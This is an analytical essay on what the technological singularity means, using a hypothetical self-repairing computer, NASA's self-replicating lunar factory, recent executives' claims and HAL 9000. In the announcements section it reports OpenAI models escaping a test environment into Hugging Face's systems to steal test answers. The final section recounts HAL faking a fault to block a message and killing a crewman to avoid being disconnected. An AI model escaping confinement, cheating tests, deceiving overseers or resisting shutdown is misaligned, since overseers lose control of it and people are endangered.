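# The singularity and the self-repairing machine: definitions, thresholds and the example of HAL

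## A computer that repairs its own power supply: the question and the terms

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history that technology would cause, usually through machines more intelligent than people. Writers disagree about what would mark it. Candidates include very fast change, a future nobody can predict, intelligence far above the human level, and machines that design better machines in a runaway loop.

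A few accounts instead place the singularity at the point where machines can look after themselves. *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) describes it as a point where AI systems would be self-sufficient and probably harder to control, though a footnote gives the more usual definition, in which a machine smarter than humans sets off explosive growth. *the last invention we would ever need…*, a World of Weird Things blog post with a picture of HAL 9000 at the top, describes one idea of the singularity as a machine that could "troubleshoot, fix and upgrade itself" without human involvement. That phrase groups fixing and upgrading as if they were one ability, which seems to be where much of the confusion about self-repair and the singularity starts.

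HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Suppose a computer like HAL, far from Earth, detects that its power supply is failing and repairs it without human help. Is this the singularity, a step towards it, or ordinary engineering?

The example is constructed; no published discussion of the singularity seems to use a power supply as its test. The idea of self-repairing machines is much older than HAL, and *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) finds it in George Eliot, E. M. Forster, John W. Campbell and J. D. Bernal. The closest engineering example is probably STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing), an experimental computer that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California built for long missions to the outer planets. Time's *A Star Is Born* compared it directly with HAL because it could diagnose its own faults and bring in spare units without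 help. The laboratory's scientists taught STAR to play blackjack and then briefly cut its electricity. When the power returned, STAR noted the interruption, resumed the game where it had stopped, and won. This is close to the example, but STAR did not have to repair its power supply, because the people who cut the power also restored it.

The other similar case comes from a novel, Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, in which people can at first stop a computer by tripping the circuit breakers in the basement. Its chips communicate through a physical effect that their manufacturer discovered. The computer works out a new theory of that effect and learns from it how to manipulate matter directly. It then uses the effect to turn rejected silicon crystal into processors and to power them. In about twenty minutes, it builds a block of hardware nearly ten times as powerful as the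 original machine. One discovery gives the computer both independence from the breakers and a large gain in intelligence, but the two need not occur together.

### Why the power supply is a special part

A power supply converts electric current to the voltages that a computer's parts need. In a desktop machine, the source is the mains and the output is a steady, low-voltage direct current. On a spaceship, the source might be a reactor or solar panels, but the job is much the same. Many supplies also send the computer a signal while every voltage is within its limits. When that signal drops, the computer resets or halts, because running on voltages outside those limits could corrupt its work.

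A computer can usually still respond when one of its other parts fails. If a memory module goes bad, for instance, the computer can stop using it and carry on with less memory. A dead power supply is different because the computer needs power to make the repair, and the sensors, the processor that would plan the work and the motors of any robot arm may all lose power at the same moment.

Early warning of a failing power supply gives the computer time to plan, but it must still remove the old unit before installing the new one, and during that gap the current must come from elsewhere. A battery can cover a short gap. Ordinary backup units for computers run for roughly five to fifteen minutes, which might be long enough to swap in a finished supply but is far too short to manufacture one. So a computer that makes its own replacement needs a second supply that can run for as long as the work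 takes, and any scenario in which HAL repairs its own power supply has to include one.

The remaining option is for a different machine to make the repair. In *Dalek*, Xie (2026) describes a software system, built around a language model, that can rebuild its own missing components. But Xie writes that "a stopped machine cannot wake itself", so a person or another machine has to restart it. In one experiment, Xie stopped one of three linked copies, and a neighbouring copy restarted it. The first attempts failed because the neighbour's code for requesting a restart contained a formatting error. Xie diagnosed the error, and the language model wrote the correction.

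Whether a neighbour's help counts as *self*-repair depends on where one draws the boundary of the machine. Xie's useful rule is that every mechanism affecting the claimed ability must belong either to the machine or to a declared host. Dalek's host provides program execution, storage and networking. These all need electricity, so Dalek's repairs require a power supply that already works. For the HAL-like computer, the same rule means deciding in advance whether the robot, the battery and the spare parts belong to the machine or are provided by its surroundings.

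### Six versions of the repair

"The computer repaired its power supply" could describe very different events. Six cases cover most of the range.

1. The machine reports the fault. It notices that a voltage is sagging and tells the crew, who do the rest. HAL gets about this far in the film, with an antenna in place of a power supply, and the astronauts come to suspect that the report is wrong.
2. The machine switches to an installed spare. A second supply is already in place and wired up, and the computer or a simple circuit moves the load across. The broken unit stays broken.
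3. The machine has a robot fit a stored spare. The robot must find the right box, take out the old unit, and connect the new one without damaging anything. People made the spare and put it on the shelf.
4. The machine makes the replacement, from components or from raw stock such as metal sheet and wire.
5. The machine designs a better supply, perhaps one that wastes less heat or lasts longer.
6. The machine keeps running the mines, factories and power stations behind the part, so that there will always be metal for the next supply and current to feed into it.

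The cases are numbered for reference and are not successive stages. A design program without a robot could carry out case 5 but not case 3. A relay can carry out case 2 without any knowledge. An automated industry could carry out case 6 for centuries, making the same mediocre power supply each time, without attempting case 5.

Cases 3, 4 and 6 differ in how much of the work someone else has already done. A thought experiment about copying illustrates this. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a 1980 summer study, includes a plan for a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. Its planners imagine a long row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. A working robot picks a fuse off a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. There are now two working robots instead of one, so in some sense the robot has reproduced.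 The planners consider this almost the most trivial case imaginable, because nearly all the complexity was already in the unfinished neighbour. They suggest measuring such a feat by the length of the shortest program that could carry it out. The fuse robot would need only enough instructions to find a fuse and a socket, whereas their upper estimate for the lunar factory was around a trillion bits, a hundred times their figure for the human genome.

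The same measure works for repair. A robot that slides a boxed power supply into a slot (case 3) does little more than the robot with the fuse. NASA's proposed development programme moves away from such trivial cases in stages. At first, a robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts. Later it gets only ingots, bars and sheets and must fabricate the parts, which corresponds roughly to case 4. In the last stage it gets ores and soil, which covers much of case 6. The planners expected each later stage to be much harder than the one before, because the machines that fabricate parts are made of parts that must also be fabricated. The same problem applies to power supplies.

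### Five kinds of looking after oneself

Five terms come up again and again in this subject, and writers often use one where they mean another.

*Self-repair* means that a system detects a fault in itself and restores the lost function without outside help. Skin does this when it closes over a cut, and STAR did it by replacing a faulty unit with a standby. Case 1 falls short because the system only detects the fault. Case 2 passes because the function is back, even though nobody has mended the dead unit. In one of Xie's experiments, the machine restored the function but a person supplied the diagnosis. The experimenter removed the component that Dalek needs to copy itself and gave the language model a description of what the missing piece should do. The model wrote a working replacement, and the copying resumed.

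NASA and Xie distinguish repair from improvement in similar ways, though their definitions are more than forty years apart. NASA counts an operation as repair only if it leaves the number of machines, their designed mass and their complexity unchanged. Xie's test is whether the target was fixed before the work began, and it handles awkward cases better. In the experiment, the rewritten component also handled some nested file paths that the original had left out, so the repaired machine was slightly better than the old one. By Xie's test, this is still maintenance, because the aim was to meet an existing specification and the improvement was a by-product.

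*Self-maintenance* is broader. It means that a system keeps itself working over time through repair, replacement, and securing energy and parts. A bacterium does this all its life by taking in food and replacing worn-out proteins. Machines tend to do only part of it. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger secures its own energy, up to a point, but it cannot change its own brushes. Xie applies the term "self-maintenance" to Dalek's rebuilding of lost components, although that does not involve finding energy. For the HAL-like computer, the difference matters once the spares run out. With four spare power supplies, case 3 can happen four times. Each time is a self-repair, but the fifth failure stops the computer for good unless it can make or obtain more supplies.

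*Self-reproduction* means that a system builds a working copy of itself that can also copy itself. When a bacterium divides, both of the resulting bacteria can divide again. NASA's planners included a check for this ability in their programme, called the Fertility Test, in which the robot's duplicate has to build a duplicate in turn. Dalek met a similar standard in software. The parent made a working offspring with the rewritten component, and the offspring used its inherited copy of that component to make a third generation.

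Repair and reproduction can occur without each other. A mule heals its wounds but almost never has offspring. A virus that infects bacteria is copied in huge numbers with hardly any machinery of its own, because it uses the infected cell's. None of the first five cases requires the HAL-like computer to build another computer. Case 6 might, if the mines and factories need computers to run them and those computers wear out.

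*Self-improvement* means that a system changes itself, or builds a successor, so that it performs better than before, not just as well as before. A pianist who practises is doing this. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, an essay sceptical of runaway AI, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) points out that the term covers quite different achievements. AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, inside a learning framework that people had designed and that stayed fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Klainerman discusses, is a program that repeatedly alters its own coding software and tests the changes on programming problems. In doing so, it changes some of the machinery it uses to make later changes.

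A bacterium maintains and copies itself without setting out to improve itself. Populations of bacteria do evolve, and can become resistant to a drug, but this happens through variation and the death of the less fit, and no single cell is working towards it. HAL shows a similar split. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that HAL kills to avoid disconnection yet makes no attempt to raise its own intelligence. (Wanting to stay switched on is also not the same as being able to keep oneself running, which is what self-maintenance requires.)

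Of the six cases, only Case 5 has to involve improvement, and there the improvement is to the power supply. A cooler, more reliable supply does not make a computer better at thinking, unless perhaps the power it saves is used to run extra processors.

*Self-sufficiency*, as applied to AI, means that AI systems and their physical infrastructure could survive and multiply indefinitely if every human died. The term describes a whole population of machines and its industry, not a single computer. Wild grassland is self-sufficient in a similar sense, since it would go on growing and seeding without people. Klainerman compares AI with living things, which sustain themselves on materials and energy from their surroundings. The corresponding ambition for AI is a system that keeps improving while drawing only on "computing resources, power, and access to data". Sunlight reaches living things without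 human work, but people have to build chip factories and run power stations to supply computing resources and electricity. In case 6, the machine would take over that work.

No existing machine is self-sufficient, but the lunar factory is a fairly detailed paper design for one that would come close. Its planners expected each factory to need power in the gigawatt range. They rejected a nuclear plant as too massive and too difficult to copy, and chose solar cells. Besides its regular output, each factory would make enough solar equipment to power its replicas. People would still be able to override the controls from outside.

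## What people have meant by the singularity

In 1847, more than a century before anyone wrote of a technological singularity, R. Thornton, the American editor of the *Primitive Expounder*, connected machines that fix their own faults with machines that outthink people. A man demonstrating a crank-driven calculator at a stop on the road to Cincinnati had told onlookers that it could handle fractions and higher mathematics as well as ordinary sums. Thornton passed on another editor's worry that such machines would harm pupils by sparing them the effort of thinking. He then speculated that better machines might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and afterwards produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind". *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists this speculation first.

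"Defects" is ambiguous here. It could mean faults, such as a worn gear in a calculator, or limitations, such as a calculator being able to multiply but not do algebra. Replacing the gear would be self-repair, and learning algebra would be self-improvement. Thornton's speculation, which reads as at least half a joke, only works if the machines do something like learning algebra, because replacing worn parts would not lead to ideas that people cannot follow.

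Later writers mostly kept the idea of machines that think but left out self-repair. By 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass people fairly quickly and at some stage to take control, but he did not call this a singularity.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word seems to come from the mathematician John von Neumann, at least as his friend Stanislaw Ulam remembered it. In a memoir published the year after von Neumann died, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating change in technology and the human way of life. The trend seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark includes no date or threshold, and no mention of intelligent machines. Von Neumann also developed a theory of machines that build copies of themselves, but the remark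 does not link that theory to the singularity.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made intelligence central to the idea. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the change that would follow to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. Part of his evidence, in the passage that Danaylov reproduces, was that novelists were finding it hard to extrapolate to an interstellar future. Vinge argued that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold technology back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

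Vinge gave the fuller and better-known version at a symposium in 1993. Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, reprints it with comments from 2003. The argument has three steps:

1. Technology will shortly create entities with greater-than-human intelligence.
2. Those entities will drive progress much faster than people can.
3. Progress will then include the creation of still more intelligent entities, at shorter and shorter intervals.

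Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and ten years later he still thought that range was reasonable.

For Vinge, the singularity is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and fast progress alone does not qualify. He suspects that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, and thinks that such progress without superhuman minds would leave people with "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

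In Vinge's account, superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Only the first way clearly excludes people. A superhuman team of humans and computers could include a technician who changes the power supplies, and it would still be Vinge's singularity. Vinge's singularity is therefore compatible with machines that depend completely on people.

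Vinge also describes a world in which the singularity never comes. Either computer hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the design work, or it would be powerful enough but nobody could organise software complex enough to use it. Both are failures of design, and neither concerns whether machines can keep themselves running. Maintenance comes up once, as work that people do in this world without a singularity. Vinge jokes that the future would be bleak for programmers, who would have to cope with centuries of old software.

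The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He describes the singularity as a period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with their machines around 2045, and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

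The event is harder to identify in this version. "Irreversibly transformed" might also describe the effect of farming or the steam engine. The merger is more concrete, since someone could check whether people had joined their brains to computers and become much more intelligent. But a merger gives no reason to expect machines that look after themselves. If anything, people would have more reason than before to keep the machines working.

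### Three schools that do not fit together

By 2007 writers were using "singularity" for all of these ideas, often in the same article. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who works on the risks of advanced AI, sorted them into three schools. Each school has a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, while people expect only about as much change as they have already seen in their lives. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

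Vinge's school is called *event horizon*, after the boundary around a black hole. Nothing inside that boundary can escape, including light. The school's core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a future made by smarter minds will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. Similarly, predicting the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would require playing chess as well as it did.

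The *intelligence explosion* school includes Yudkowsky and the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it runs into physical limits.

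The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims tend to conflict. A forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well past the arrival of AI that is smarter than people. This contradicts the event-horizon school, which holds that nobody can make predictions about a world run by smarter minds. It also contradicts the intelligence-explosion school, because progress should become much faster than the old curve once the designers think at the speed of transistors. The event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools also seem to conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. If the future after superhuman intelligence is *absolutely* unpredictable, nobody can know that it contains a chain reaction.

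In its strong form, the event-horizon claim looks like the weakest of the three. It is possible to predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. A poor chess player could not have named Deep Blue's next move but could have safely predicted that Deep Blue would win. Some constraints also apply to any mind, however intelligent, so we can predict that a superhuman computer will need electricity.

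Which writers belong to which school is also debatable. Danaylov thinks that Vinge belongs equally to the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools, and the 1993 essay supports this, since Vinge calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity in one place and the "intellectual runaway" its essence in another. Writers disagree about Kurzweil too. Yudkowsky associates him with smooth, predictable curves, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict.

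Yudkowsky also complains that many definitions of the singularity are only definitions. An old set of frequently asked questions from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Even if there is such a time, nothing in particular follows from it. Defining the singularity as the point where machines can maintain themselves would have the same problem, because anyone who used that definition would still have to argue that something important happens next.

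### Attempts at a common definition

In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden tries to rescue the term by finding what accounts of the singularity share. Eden argues that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

Acceleration means that some quantity grows faster and faster. Different authors have chosen intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy through matter as that quantity. Discontinuity means a turning point in history, which could take a few hours or several decades. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond the human level that IQ would no longer be a useful measure of them. Eden and the other editors of a 2013 essay collection left superintelligence out of an earlier definition because they took it to be implied.

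The formula may not fit even the accounts Eden has in mind. Von Neumann's remark, which Eden treats as the origin of the term, does not mention superintelligence, and Vinge thinks it is about something else. Smooth exponential curves alone have no obvious discontinuity. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but thinks that, on a cosmic scale, the next step will be no more important than earlier ones. Eden counts him as a critic, so the agreement comes partly from deciding that those who disagree are not describing a singularity.

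More usefully, Eden observes in the report that "singularity" refers to two quite different events. One is the arrival of superintelligent machines, which writers often present as a grave danger. The other is the technological enhancement of human beings, which they usually present as a triumph. A computer's ability to repair itself could matter a good deal to the danger, since it might make the machine harder to stop, but it has little bearing on human enhancement.

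Ihor Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives up on finding common features and offers two definitions that a mathematician could work with. A *weak singularity* happens when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. A *strong singularity* happens when machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. If A(t) is the level of AI at time t, the strong singularity is the date n for which

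lim A(t) = ∞ as t → n.

This requires much more than fast growth. Something that doubles every year becomes enormous, but it is still finite on every date. The quantity 1/(10 − t) is 1 when t is 9, 10 when t is 9.9 and 100 when t is 9.99, and it has no finite value when t is 10. Kendiukhov knows that no real machine could become infinitely intelligent, and uses the infinity as an idealisation, a sign that one pattern of growth is about to give way to another. The weak singularity does not require acceleration, since machines that improved at a steady or even a slowing rate could still overtake people eventually.

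Kendiukhov argues that the strong definition is the safe one, because reaching infinity means passing every lower threshold. This is true of thresholds on the scale of intelligence, but not of definitions that measure something else, such as Kurzweil's merger or a machine's ability to do without people. The model deliberately leaves out the economy and the means of production, so A(t) can rise to infinity without any account of who supplies the electricity.

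### The six cases under each definition

The table shows whether each of the six versions of the repair would be enough for a singularity, assuming that nothing else about the computer or the world is remarkable.

| What would count as the singularity | Cases 1 to 4: report the fault, switch to a spare, fit a spare, make a supply | Case 5: design a better supply | Case 6: run the industry behind it |
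|---|---|---|---|
| Machines remedy their defects, then think beyond human understanding (Thornton) | Remedy only, and not in case 1 | Remedy only | Remedy only |
| Human affairs cannot go on as before (von Neumann) | No | No | Possibly |
| Intelligence greater than human (Vinge; Kendiukhov's weak form) | No | No | Not by itself |
| Change so fast and deep that human life is never the same (Kurzweil) | No | No | Possibly |
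| Minds build better minds in a loop (intelligence explosion) | No | Only if it leads to better designers | No |
| Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together (Eden) | No | No | No |
| Infinite intelligence at a finite date (Kendiukhov's strong form) | No | No | No |

Cases 1 to 4 meet none of the definitions, largely because they change neither the computer's intelligence nor the rest of the world.

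The better power supply in Case 5 would start an intelligence explosion only if it led to a better designer, that designer produced a further gain, and so on. Case 5 looks more promising because it involves invention, but a program could be better than any engineer at designing power supplies and have no other talent, just as chess programs have been better than any grandmaster for decades.

Case 6 has two "possibly" entries because of its side effects. If machines ran all the mines, factories and power stations, most people's working lives would change, and von Neumann or Kurzweil might well have called the result a singularity. The same industry on a distant moon, making power supplies only for itself, would not qualify, because it would not change human life.

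Few definitions of the singularity mention upkeep. Danaylov lists sixteen (the seventeenth place is for the reader's own), and apart from Thornton's, only two come near the subject in the passages he quotes. The futurist John Smart describes a change after which technology becomes "fully autonomous in its self-development", surpasses the human mind, or improves itself almost instantly. If only one of these happens first, the others soon follow. Self-development is closer to improvement than to repair, but a technology that depended on human electricians would hardly be *fully* autonomous.

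The other is Ted Kaczynski, who carried out a bombing campaign against modern technology. Kaczynski imagined a society so complex that people could no longer make the decisions needed to keep it running. They would leave those decisions to machines, which they could not then switch off without destroying themselves. This scenario differs from the HAL example because it requires only that people depend on the machines to survive, even if the machines still depend on people.

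### Announcements that it has begun

Since 2025, several heads of AI and technology companies have said that the singularity is here or close, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. The phrase comes from the event-horizon school, but the rest of the essay mostly describes accelerating change. In Altman's account, the singularity "happens bit by bit", wonders become routine, and progress follows one smooth curve that looks steep ahead and flat behind. Altman also predicts what the coming years will bring, which should be impossible for someone past the event horizon as Vinge described it. The essay also draws on the idea of an intelligence explosion. Researchers were using AI to speed up AI research, and Altman called this a "larval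 version of recursive self-improvement", while making clear that no system was yet rewriting its own code without people.

The passage on robots comes closest to the machine that looks after itself. Altman writes that robots able to build other robots, and in some sense data centres able to build other data centres, are not far off. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots could then mine and refine minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories, they could make more robots, which could build chip factories and data centres. This is case 6 with self-reproduction added, and it closely resembles NASA's lunar factory, moved to Earth. But Altman is interested in it because it would speed up progress. He does not ask whether the machines could carry on without people. He also does not make the robots a condition of the singularity, since he announces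 the takeoff and notes a few lines later that robots are not yet walking the streets.

Altman was blunter in July 2026, when he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to steal the answers to the test. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, Altman's singularity begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. By that definition, almost any new ability can count as further evidence, and it is hard to think of anything that would count against it.

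Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had made the same announcement in January. LaPresse (2026) reported that Musk described the singularity as an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, and compared it to an event horizon. His description includes acceleration, weak singularity and discontinuity, which make up nearly all of Eden's formula. Musk's examples meet a lower standard. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that he considered a website where AI programs post messages to one another to be the beginning of the singularity. Electrek (2026) compares the announcements with Musk's earlier forecast that AI would match people in general ability by 2025, which he changed to 2026 after 2025 ended without that happening.

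Demis Hassabis of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has been more careful. In May 2026 he closed a Google product event by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity", and then told Semafor that he interprets the word to mean the era people are living in now. At an event that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) co-hosted, he predicted that people would recognise the foothills only when they looked back in ten years, and that AI with general human ability could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Hassabis is using the word for accelerating change, without implying a wall or a chain reaction.

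In *Welcome to the singularity*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports two further announcements. In August the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st. They called the term fuzzy but gave unusually specific evidence. New sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50 per cent in a year, and the typical new customer was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Clark cited Vinge for the idea that AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace. In Vinge's essay, that is a consequence of the singularity, which is itself the creation of superhuman minds.

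Scientific research is accelerating. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, covering more than 370 outstanding problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI helped produce in ten days of November, including a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The article concludes that this is not yet a "post-human Singularity", because people still choose the problems, suggest the first strategies and interpret the results, but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Both judgements can be right if "threshold" refers to speed and "post-human" refers to who is in charge.

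Most of the experts who replied to Altman in July used a stricter test: whether AI improves itself without people. Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gathers several of the replies. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the claim, since Altman did not expect AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research until March 2028. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the beginnings of self-improvement, because AI systems still could not keep learning from experience. Bostrom also warned that people inside the singularity might not be able to tell, just as a person who falls into a black hole notices nothing special on crossing the event horizon.

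TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports the views of two South Africans who both treated self-improvement as the test for the singularity. The technology investor Steven Boykey Sidley thought it had started, because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would design and write its own next version with little human involvement. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, accepted the test but disagreed that it had been met. They presumably differ over how much human help is too much, and the same question makes it hard to decide whether a computer has repaired *itself*.

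Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, was the only commentator to mention maintenance. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve losing control of an AI that set its own goals and had "the ability to self-sustain". The Hugging Face incident showed none of this, since the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson did not say what self-sustaining would involve. A program that copied itself to rented computers might qualify, or it might also have to run the power stations.

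In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word, which was a little unfair to Hassabis, who had tried. Marcus went through several definitions and argued that the world met none of them, because people could still switch the systems off, had not merged with computers, and had not built a machine that matched the best human experts in every field. Results in mathematics over the following months have weakened the last point, at least for that field, but they don't affect the other two.

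Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, object to the idea of machines overtaking humans. The two Sydney academics argue, in a passage that The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes, that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, the weak singularity has no definite date, because machine and human intelligence can't be compared on a single scale.

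### Is it a faith?

People who expect a singularity and think they should help bring it about safely have sometimes called themselves Singularitarians. Critics have long said that this outlook works like a religion, and they usually mock it as "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven at the end of the world. Eden lists several scholars who have made the comparison seriously, including two groups in the 2013 collection.

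The singularity resembles a religious prophecy. It involves a day on which everything changes, a being far greater than humans and, in some versions, an escape from death. Kurzweil expects the singularity to change the meaning of death. Altman said in July that he had been waiting for it his whole life. When a predicted date passes, some believers choose a later one.

Yudkowsky replies that the charge usually comes from people who have met the idea third-hand, in a blog post about a newspaper article, and have picked up none of the three theses. Each thesis has premises and a conclusion, and a critic can attack the premises. Eden's reply is similar, except that he mostly blames the cinema. In his view critics keep refuting *The Terminator*, in which a malevolent machine hunts people down, although nearly all the serious authors reject that story and worry about machines that are indifferent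 to people. (He exempts *2001* as one of the subtler films.)

This seems right about the arguments. A comforting belief can still be true, and Kurzweil's hope of not dying is no evidence about the growth of computing power. The feelings of people who ask whether machines can make themselves more intelligent cannot settle that question.

The charge is stronger against the announcements, though. Vinge gave a range of dates, said what would have to happen, and described the signs that would show he was wrong. Someone who says that the singularity is the present era, or that it arrives so gently that life feels normal, gives doubters nothing to check.

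## HAL 9000 and other fictional machines that look after themselves

Fiction is often more specific than theory about how a machine might keep going without people. A story about a computer on a long voyage usually has to cover who does the repairs, because sooner or later something on the ship has to break, while a definition of the singularity can leave this out. But fiction is evidence only of what people have imagined, and a writer can make any repair succeed.

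HAL exists in two main versions. Stanley Kubrick's film *2001* opened in April 1968. The novel by Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick, came out a few months later. The two versions differ in who carries out the repairs, who decides to disconnect HAL, and how much the audience learns about HAL's reasons.

### A ship that could almost run itself

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Clarke gives HAL charge of almost everything aboard the spaceship Discovery. HAL checks the air, the temperature and the hull, corrects the course, and watches over three astronauts in hibernation. The two who are awake, David Bowman and Frank Poole, joke that they are "caretakers or janitors aboard a ship that could really run itself". The narrator adds that they would be indignant to learn how much truth the joke contained.

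HAL also has instructions for managing without the astronauts. Every twelve hours one of them must advance a timer, and if they miss this twice in a row, HAL assumes that both are incapacitated. It then tries to wake the sleeping crew members. If that fails, it radios Earth, and if Earth does not answer, it does whatever it thinks necessary to protect the ship and continue the mission. The film's HAL has a similar role. Garfinkel (1997), in the magazine article *Happy Birthday, HAL*, notes that HAL could complete the mission alone if something happened to the crew.

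HAL monitors and steers the ship, but people do nearly all the manual work of maintaining it. In the novel, Bowman spends three hours of each morning on instrument readings and tests, three hours of the afternoon touring the ship, and part of the evening cleaning and doing odd jobs. Poole sprays sealant over a hole that a speck of dust has punched in the hull. The ship's electricity comes from a nuclear reactor about three hundred feet behind the crew's quarters. Cameras and instruments monitor the reactor, but a person would have to go outside to examine it directly.

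### The AE-35 unit, step by step

The trouble starts with the AE-35 unit, in the novel a circuit card about the size of a postcard, which helps to keep the main antenna pointing at Earth. HAL predicts that it will fail within seventy-two hours and recommends replacing it with one of the two spares on board. This is case 1 of the six versions of the power-supply repair, in which the machine reports a fault and people do the rest. HAL goes a little further than case 1 requires, since it claims to predict the fault.

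Poole goes out in a pod, a one-person capsule with mechanical arms, and changes the card with his gloved hands. HAL cuts the antenna's power so that the dish cannot swing and hit him, moves the pod's lights when he is working in his own shadow, restores the power, and tests the new card in ten seconds. This is very close to case 3, with Poole in the place of the robot. If the crew count as part of the ship, the ship has repaired itself, but HAL has not repaired itself because it could not have fitted the card without Poole, or at least nobody asked it to try.

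Bowman then tests the old card in the workshop and finds nothing wrong with it, even under a heavy overload. On Earth, two other HAL 9000 computers examine the same data and conclude that Discovery's HAL made a mistake. Comparing several computers is a sensible way to find faults, and here the fault seems to be in HAL's own fault detection. HAL rejects this conclusion, predicts that the replacement card will fail too, and tells Bowman, "I am incapable of making an error."

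Mission Control orders the astronauts to disconnect HAL and let a computer on Earth fly the ship. Purely as maintenance, this is case 2, because HAL is the faulty unit and the computer on Earth is the installed spare. The only real drawback is the radio delay. The best repair for Discovery therefore requires disconnecting HAL, which HAL prevents. A machine that looks after "itself" could be looking after the ship or only the computer, and in this scene the two conflict.

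The antenna swings away from Earth before Mission Control can finish giving the order. HAL announces that the card has failed as predicted, although in the novel HAL has faked the failure in order to cut off the message. The astronauts have another spare but decide not to plug it in yet. Clarke points out that no householder replaces a blown fuse before finding out why it blew. Likewise, a computer that replaces its failed power supply without finding out why it failed may burn out its last spare.

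Poole goes outside again to fetch the second card. He has put his pod under HAL's remote control so that it can come to him if his safety line breaks. HAL drives the pod into him at about ten miles an hour.

The film changes several of these steps. Bowman, not Poole, collects the first unit. When he and Poole find nothing wrong with it, HAL suggests, quite reasonably, putting it back and letting it fail so that they can trace the cause. The astronauts agree, but they retreat to a pod and decide, without an order from Mission Control, to disconnect HAL if the unit keeps working. HAL reads their lips through the window and kills Poole while he is out replacing the unit.

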